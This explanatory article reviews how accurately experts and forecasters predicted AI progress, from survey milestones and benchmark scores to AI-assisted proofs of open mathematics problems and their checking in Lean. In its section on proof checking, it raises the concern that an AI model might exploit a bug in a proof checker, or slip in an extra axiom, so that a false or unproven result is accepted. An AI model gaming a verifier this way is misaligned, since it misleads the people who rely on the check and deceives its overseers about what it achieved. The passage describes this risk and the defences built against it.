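| Find and prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Proving by 2026, finding in doubt |
| Play any new computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Open |

Alexander's three judges all counted the poker task as achieved because of Pluribus, a program that beat strong players at Texas hold 'em in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 still said this task was five years away, and they made the same mistake about writing simple code.

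It is less clear whether AI has achieved the essay task. Alexander counts it as achieved in 2023. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress*, a February 2023 analysis by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, counts it as not achieved. The survey asked for "high grades", but a history teacher gave the researcher's ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution 5 out of 9, a solid pass. The size of the forecast's error also depends on the version of the question. In one version, the forecast matches Alexander's date of 2023 exactly, but the published average was 2026.

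Angry Birds and laundry were both overdue when Alexander wrote. Angry Birds may already have been "feasible" as defined, because a rich laboratory might have been able to build a champion but had no reason to bother. That explanation is less plausible for laundry, since a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would presumably be worth a lot of money.

The evidence on the Putnam contest is indirect but strong. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It also reports that within a couple of months AI agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers accepted. A system that can do both should have little trouble with the Putnam's undergraduate problems.

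Those results also come close to meeting the theorem task, but a strict judge could decide that they fall short. The task requires the AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself, whereas people had posed the open questions. Even so, the researchers got the order of events badly wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or settle a famous open problem in mathematics. In August 2026 Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor.

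The last task in the table resembles ARC-AGI-3, where the best models now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But those games are small grid puzzles, while the survey asked about a randomly chosen computer game, which could be a difficult one. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the adventure game Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps spread over months. A month later, Claude Fable finished a remake of it in about 50 hours, which is not far from a ten-year-old's time, according to Planned Obsolescence. Neither result shows how well a model can play an arbitrary game after ten minutes with it.

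### How good the researchers' forecasts were

*Scoring forecasts* checked the 2016 dates after about six and a half years. If forecasters are well calibrated, the number of tasks achieved should be close to the sum of the probabilities they gave. The sum was about nine, and ten tasks had happened. The Rethink Priorities researcher also computed the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities:

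Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. The general pace of their forecasts was about right, since they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

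The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Their score of 0.21 was the same as someone would get by giving all 32 tasks a 31% chance, knowing only that ten would be achieved. The scoring method was rough and slightly unfair to the experts, but even a somewhat better score would show only modest skill. They underestimated AI in text and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics.

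The 2022 forecasts look far worse in Alexander's grading. Nine tasks arrived before their median date and none arrived after it, but the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no task could have been late by the time he graded them. The stronger evidence of poor forecasting is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. With 32 tasks, good forecasters should see about three such surprises. The eight were not independent, though. By the judges' count, ChatGPT alone accounted for five new achievements three months after the survey closed, and the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

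Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the experts expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did. He suggests that people without a detailed model of a problem pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as three for easy tasks and five to ten for middling ones, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 experts were partly lucky that AI's big advances came when their usual number of years had passed.

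Grading also requires judgement. Alexander's table for 2016 lists speech transcription and building a 3D scene from video as achieved, but his table for 2022 lists both as still open.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for argument about whether they were right. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The median forecast was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

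Subject experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, so AI researchers' lack of forecasting practice does not fully explain the underestimates.

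AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about that year's scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
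| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those in Steinhardt's contest. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters were an unusual group, recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey of researchers. Within the group, those with earlier and later dates for human-level AI did about equally well, so expecting rapid progress doesn't seem to explain the accuracy of the forecasts.

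Epoch AI attributes the low forecasts for Cybench to two habits in the forecasters' explanations. Some noted that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified puzzled Epoch AI, which thought only 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. A later audit by OpenAI found faults in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks. If none of those were solvable, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, less than the forecast. Some must be solvable, by luck or memorization, because the models Epoch AI ran have together solved 87% of the tasks. Even so, the forecast may have been too high because of the faulty tasks, not because the forecasters overestimated the models.

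In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a more permanent record of forecasts by repeatedly surveying experts and superforecasters. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The median expert predicted that the top score on the hardest programming-contest problems in the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. A model had already reached 33% when the institute published the forecasts. Predictions varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute repeated a question from the first survey for the first time, which will help show whether the panel's dates keep moving back as those of the surveyed researchers did.

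The panel's results also show why the wording of a forecast matters. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-winning novels and outdoing every software engineer. A reader objected that the experts had instead predicted what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, and the institute corrected its report. The two figures can differ greatly, because someone could be certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario without believing it has a 23% chance of coming true.

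### A 4% forecast on FrontierMath

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with questions that AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sets out. One was about Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied the question, and in February 2026 traders on Manifold put the chance of a top score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%. The price on *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* was still 4% in May, with these odds for the whole range:

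| Best score in 2026 | Under 50% | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | 90% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traders' estimate, May | 12% | 15% | 30% | 27% | 12% | 4% |

One trader commented that the best result across all models at the time was 42%, or 20 of 48 problems. More than doubling that within months looked unlikely.

Epoch AI then released a corrected version of the test on June 12, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. If the old answer key would have rejected a correct answer to each of those 19 faulty problems, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original test, and nobody could have reached the 90% that traders had priced at 4%.

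Days after the correction, in June, traders in another market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance of a Tier 4 score of at least 80% in 2026 at more than 98%. They would hardly have been so sure with half the year left unless such a score had already appeared or was clearly about to. The best score of the year is therefore very probably in one of the top two ranges, shown in the last two columns. In May, traders had given these ranges a combined chance of 16%, with 12% for a score between 80% and 90% and 4% for a score of 90% or more.

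Corrections could account for most of the jump behind this error, but getting past 80% also took better models or luck. If the 20 solved problems were all sound and the seven removed problems were among the unsolved ones, removing those seven raises the score from 20 out of 48 to 20 out of 41, or 49%. If the models had also been right about all 12 problems with a faulty key, the score becomes 32 out of 41, or 78%. Even this most favourable case falls short of 80%.

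A single miss at 4% is little evidence that the traders forecast badly, since about one in 25 events given that probability should happen. The market was also small, with 33 traders in May. But the case shows that forecasting a score partly means forecasting what will happen to the test. Under Manifold's rules, an updated version of comparable difficulty would count. Metaculus, another forecasting site, had included Tier 4 in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* and annulled that part of the question. Such annulments are sensible, but they remove some of the largest surprises from the forecasting record.

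### Which way the errors run

When forecasts of benchmark scores were wrong, they usually underestimated AI. This happened with MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro and almost certainly FrontierMath Tier 4. Forecasts overestimated AI on the altered-picture test and SWE-bench Verified, where the test itself may be at fault. The underestimates were also larger, with a miss of 38 points on MATH compared with seven on SWE-bench Verified. But the misses are not independent evidence, because a few general advances, such as reasoning models, raised many scores at once.

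Physical tasks have tended to show the opposite pattern. Laundry missed the date forecast for it in 2016, and researchers became more cautious about work in the physical world. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of being able to replace truck drivers by 2027. In both later surveys they gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants than they had in 2016, but an earlier date for AI researchers. It is too early to say whether the 2016 forecast for truck drivers was wrong, because 2027 has not arrived.

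Forecasts of economic and social effects have been both too low and too high. AI Digest's forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, since the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even from $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. The same forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

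High revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI can take over whole jobs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin argues that the gap between AI's performance on cleanly specified tasks and on messy real-world work is among the biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting. His evidence includes AI managers that struggled to run a real café and shop. This gap may not show up in lists of forecasts, because tasks that are easy to specify and grade are often easier for AI too.

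Planned Obsolescence reviews a list of ten predictions from January 2026, half of them given an 80% chance of coming true that year and half a 20% chance. In August it estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but the gains were uneven. One of the 80% predictions was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and one of the 20% predictions was that it could write a paper fit for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, Planned Obsolescence considered the paper achieved in spirit, since AI could do the mathematics even if it explained it badly, but it was still unclear whether AI could organise the party.

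## Unsolved problems in mathematics and computer science as a test

AI has beaten forecasts by the widest margin in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Just before the proof appeared in November, they expected it in 2035. Some of those forecasts were stale, but people with good track records made similar errors, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

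An open problem, meaning a question nobody has answered yet, makes a good test of AI because there is no answer for a model to memorise and because capable people have usually tried and failed. Both advantages depend on the problem really being open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found them in published papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Weil deleted the post after a backlash.

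Open problems also have drawbacks. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it, so each problem can serve as a test only once. Some problems are central to a field, while others are open only because nobody has spent a week on them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes a complaint from a lecture Tao gave in 2026: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao added that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

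### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected 1,217 of them on a website. By the end of 2025 many people were trying AI on them. Bloom says many of the problems AI solved were obscure, had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website listed them, and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who did report their failures, ran a proof-searching agent on 353 Erdős statements and settled nine, or 2.5%. Some of the nine were parts or variants of problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

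In March 2026, a model for the first time solved a problem on FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved questions. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to settle in several attempts. Two users got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and three other models could then solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI had put the conjecture in its lowest tier, "moderately interesting", and in July it dropped what appears to be the same problem, on hypergraphs, for not meeting that standard.

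The disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May was a much bigger result. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI general-purpose reasoning model proved him wrong, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI had been trying the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

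On 19 July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to move each point of space to another point. Under the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near a point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then a second polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's map in three-dimensional space meets this condition, but no polynomial map undoes it. Anyone with algebra software can check this by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the check is quick and that a brute-force search would have been unlikely to find the map.

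On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents new results that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra obtained on ten problems. The tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model failed to solve.

The first Millennium problem solved by AI was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time (a "blowup"). On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument over credit that followed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof with a lot of AI help, and on 20 November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's,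 in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

In October AI overturned two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Standard methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. Many of their proofs that other tasks are slow rest on this assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method with an exponent of 1.9992. For a million numbers that saves about 1% of the work at best, so the method has no practical use, but any exponent below 2 disproves the assumption. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which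 Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof.

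In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that the proof has a computer certificate and that experts have read and understood it.

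Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how far the count of primes differs from a smooth estimate. Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, which would keep this difference about as small as possible. Alpöge and Claude proved this and a more general version. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, they published the proof only as computer code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

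### How a computer checks a proof

Checking a proof in ordinary prose is slow, and AI companies can misjudge their own models' work. In February 2026 the First Proof project released ten research questions that its contributors had answered but whose answers they had not published. OpenAI judged in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably right. It had also believed a sixth was right, but that proof turned out to be wrong. In the project's second round, thirty expert referees had to grade 39 submissions from four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed.

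Most of the recent results avoid this work by using Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies standard definitions and theorems.

Lean code can compile and still not prove what its author claims. It might redefine a word in the theorem to make the theorem trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or exploit a bug in the kernel. Eight days before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug?

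The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the release. Experts had already vetted the statement, because it was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

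The last of Buzzard's questions became more pressing during 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, and that some people worried an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. But he had just built a checker that was formally proved never to accept a false theorem, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

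Checking a long proof by hand can take months. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Formal checking has two main drawbacks. The first is that formal proofs can be much longer than written ones. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages of prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain. The second is that Lean checks only the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.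 The Lean proof can establish the theorem without showing that the argument in the paper works.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The results so far show what AI can do at its best but not how often it succeeds. In August 2026 Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open. He picked 65, which became 68 conjectures because two of the problems had to be stated as more than one conjecture. His main condition was that a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. He did not cap the difficulty, and he admits that the choice is subjective and leans towards his own interests. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum.

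A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has a command line, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access or human help. A separate program compares the finished proof with Epoch AI's trusted copy of the conjecture and rejects any proof that uses extra axioms.

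Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. With only two successes, the 3% rate is very uncertain. If the 68 were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10%.

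Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but the result did not count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the correct prices, the solution cost $405.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once:

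| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How small can numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
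| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every small tree? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible when a network must avoid a given pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. No two subsets of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum, and the same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers with this property, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction reduced the largest number to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

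Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has a proof that can be outlined without advanced mathematics. If nine people are split into three groups of three, with everyone friends inside each group and no friendships between groups, there are nine friendships. Since no group has four members, there is no chain of four friends and nobody has three friends. The conjecture implies that with ten friendships among nine people, however they are arranged, both patterns must appear. In general, it says that a network of n people with more than (k − 2)n/2 friendships contains every possible tree on k people, where a tree is a connected network without loops. With k = 4 and n = 9, this threshold is nine.

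Astra's proof lines the people up in every possible order and counts the friends of whoever is first in line. Everyone comes first equally often, and each friendship involves two people, so with m friendships the average count is 2m/n. The main step is an inductive argument showing that if some tree on k people is missing from the network, this average is at most k − 2. Then

2m/n ≤ k − 2, and so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

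So any network with more friendships than that contains all of the trees. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades without finding it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists later solutions from any source. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

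### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems covers a wider range of mathematics, but only problems whose solutions an ordinary program can check. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The grid has 446,224 cells, so trying every way of filling it is infeasible. A computer can check a finished grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

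Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three, including Bloom, reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have tried a problem that is at least ten years old |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good |
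| Major advance | People across a broad area, such as number theory, would take notice |
| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

For the 14-problem pilot version of *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asked contributors how long the best-suited mathematician would need to have an even chance of solving a problem. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, though mathematicians warned that such guesses might be no better than noise.

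Each problem has its own checking program, or verifier. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. A verifier can confirm a solution but can't establish that none exists, and Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Verifiers can also be faulty. In July 2026 Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems and removed two because their verifiers might not accept a correct solution. One of the two, about untying knots, had been in the breakthrough tier.

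Epoch AI gives each model four runs per problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per run. It retires each problem once someone solves it, so it reports which problems have been solved but gives no percentage score for each model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) records two important solutions in August. Huang and colleagues worked with AI to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, a problem in the major-advance tier. A team of three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix. Epoch AI initially credited the M23 solution to humans and provisionally credited the matrix to AI.

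The difference came from a strict rule that counted a solution as AI's only if AI had clearly supplied the main ideas. One member of the M23 team said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. On 16 September Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was essential but did not work alone. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions whenever an analysis allows only two categories. That seems a reasonable default for measuring what AI makes possible, but it would exaggerate what AI can do unaided. Anyone who follows the suggestion will also count more AI solutions than before, even though no model has improved.

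### Why famous problems fall while most of a sample stays open

AI's success rate on open problems depends heavily on which problems it tries and how hard:

| Problems | Who tried | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 353 formal Erdős statements | A proof-searching agent | 9 (2.5%) |
| About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI's unreleased model, mostly with one prompt each | 372 solved or advanced (about 9%) |
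| Bloom's 68 conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at $300 | 2 (3%) |
| The same 68 | GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 5 (7%) |
| The same 68 | Anyone, by 29 October | 17 (25%) |

The figure of about 4,000 comes from Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Because the 372 include partial progress, the share of problems that the model fully solved must be below 9%. Even a low success rate produces many headlines when a company tries thousands of problems, so a reader who sees only the announcements could easily conclude that AI can now solve most open problems.

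Bloom's list is also harder than a typical collection, partly because he chose from the problems still unsolved in August 2026, after AI had already solved three to five of the same standard. If he had made the list a year earlier and included those, AI would have solved between 7% and 10% of it after the official run, not 3%.

The $300 limit has to cover both finding a proof and translating it into Lean. A model that discovered something like the unit distance proof might well run out of money long before finishing the 1.2 million lines of code. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can't do the mathematics. OpenAI reported at Astra's launch that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but those problems have known answers and don't require a Lean translation.

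Costs per solution differ for a similar reason. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each to find, excluding spending on failed problems and on formalising the proofs. Epoch AI's official run cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each, including failures and formalisation. Its further attempts brought the total to over $220,000 for five solutions.

More attempts help with some problems. Astra's record on the Erdős–Sós conjecture suggests that it has a one-in-three chance of solving the problem each time. At that rate, a single attempt will usually fail, but five attempts will all fail only 13% of the time. Repeated attempts didn't help with most of Bloom's list, though. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved. If the average chance of success had been even 5%, eight or nine of those attempts should have worked.

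Yet at least five of those 56 conjectures had been resolved by the end of October. Repeating the same attempts does not explain this, but stronger models or much larger budgets probably do, along with any human contributions. The companies' best results come from models that outsiders cannot test, so a public model's score can understate what the companies' internal models can do.

The amount of human guidance also affects what a result shows. According to Torres, Quanta contrasted most of OpenAI's October results, which needed only a single prompt, with the Riemann proof, which came from months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge says he brought two ideas together and guided Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. FrontierMath Erdős allows no such help. The benchmark is better evidence of what a model can do alone on a small budget, while the Riemann proof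 shows more about what a skilled mathematician can achieve with AI.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that AI's success on the Riemann hypothesis can't be dismissed as selective reporting. Earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He is right that nobody chose it after the fact, and it is much stronger evidence than another surprising result from a long list. But one success is not enough to estimate a success rate, and an expert had put months of work into this problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that a research version of Claude had already made a major improvement on decades-old work on it. Other famous problems may not have received nearly as much effort.

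### Are the ideas new?

Mathematicians disagree about whether AI has contributed new ideas or only combined known ones very well. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (July 2026) says that even the most impressive AI results so far have applied known techniques, and that inventing a new theory would be a significant further step.

Bloom is harder to place on either side. He calls AI's solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other famous Erdős problems a watershed, because many mathematicians had written papers on them. When he chose the 68 conjectures, he expected a solution to any of them to very probably contain important new ideas. But he and Adamczewski also warn that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to an old method that everyone missed. The first solutions fit both descriptions. Astra proved problem 126 in three apparently different ways, all elementary and fairly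 short. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and says it will take time to work out how it relates to the large body of earlier work.

The strategies for the fluid equations came largely from humans. In September Tao (2026) praised Alpöge and Buckmaster for a remarkable achievement, but described it as extending an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. That approach repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the larger motion amplifies them until they dominate it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that November's stronger Navier–Stokes proof also followed one of the expected routes. It starts from a computer-calculated approximate solution and proves that an exact solution exists close to it.

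The Riemann proof is the hardest to judge. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on a notion of multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Alpöge expected the length alone to astonish his colleagues. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, but he also knows the proof best. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in several areas of number theory.

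In March Tao had said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Alpöge's account is accurate, the proof probably makes a new connection. It is unclear whether it also contains a new type of mathematics, because hardly anyone understands the proof yet. A good test would be whether mathematicians start using its methods on other problems.

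Tao has also worried that AI solutions could make this kind of progress less likely. On 3 September Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem is valuable less for its answer, which would hardly change weather forecasting, than for what people learn by solving it. In his view, a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. There is already some evidence against this. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so an AI-generated result seems to have helped produce a much greater one within six weeks.

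Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial intermediate statements should be is often much harder than proving them. Claude's part in the Riemann proof suggests that AI can now work out some of these statements within a large project. But people posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so these successes are little evidence about whether AI can find questions worth asking.

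## Putting tasks of different difficulty on one scale

A quarter of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős had solutions by late October 2026, but that figure does not show how much harder the rest are. Some may need only a slightly better model, and others decades of new mathematics.

A test score doesn't show how hard the missed questions are. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of two tests. On the first, the questions it missed are only a little harder than the ones it got right, so next year's model may get nearly all of them. On the second, the missed questions are research problems, and the score may stay at 80% for years. Someone extrapolating from past scores could easily make the same forecast for both tests.

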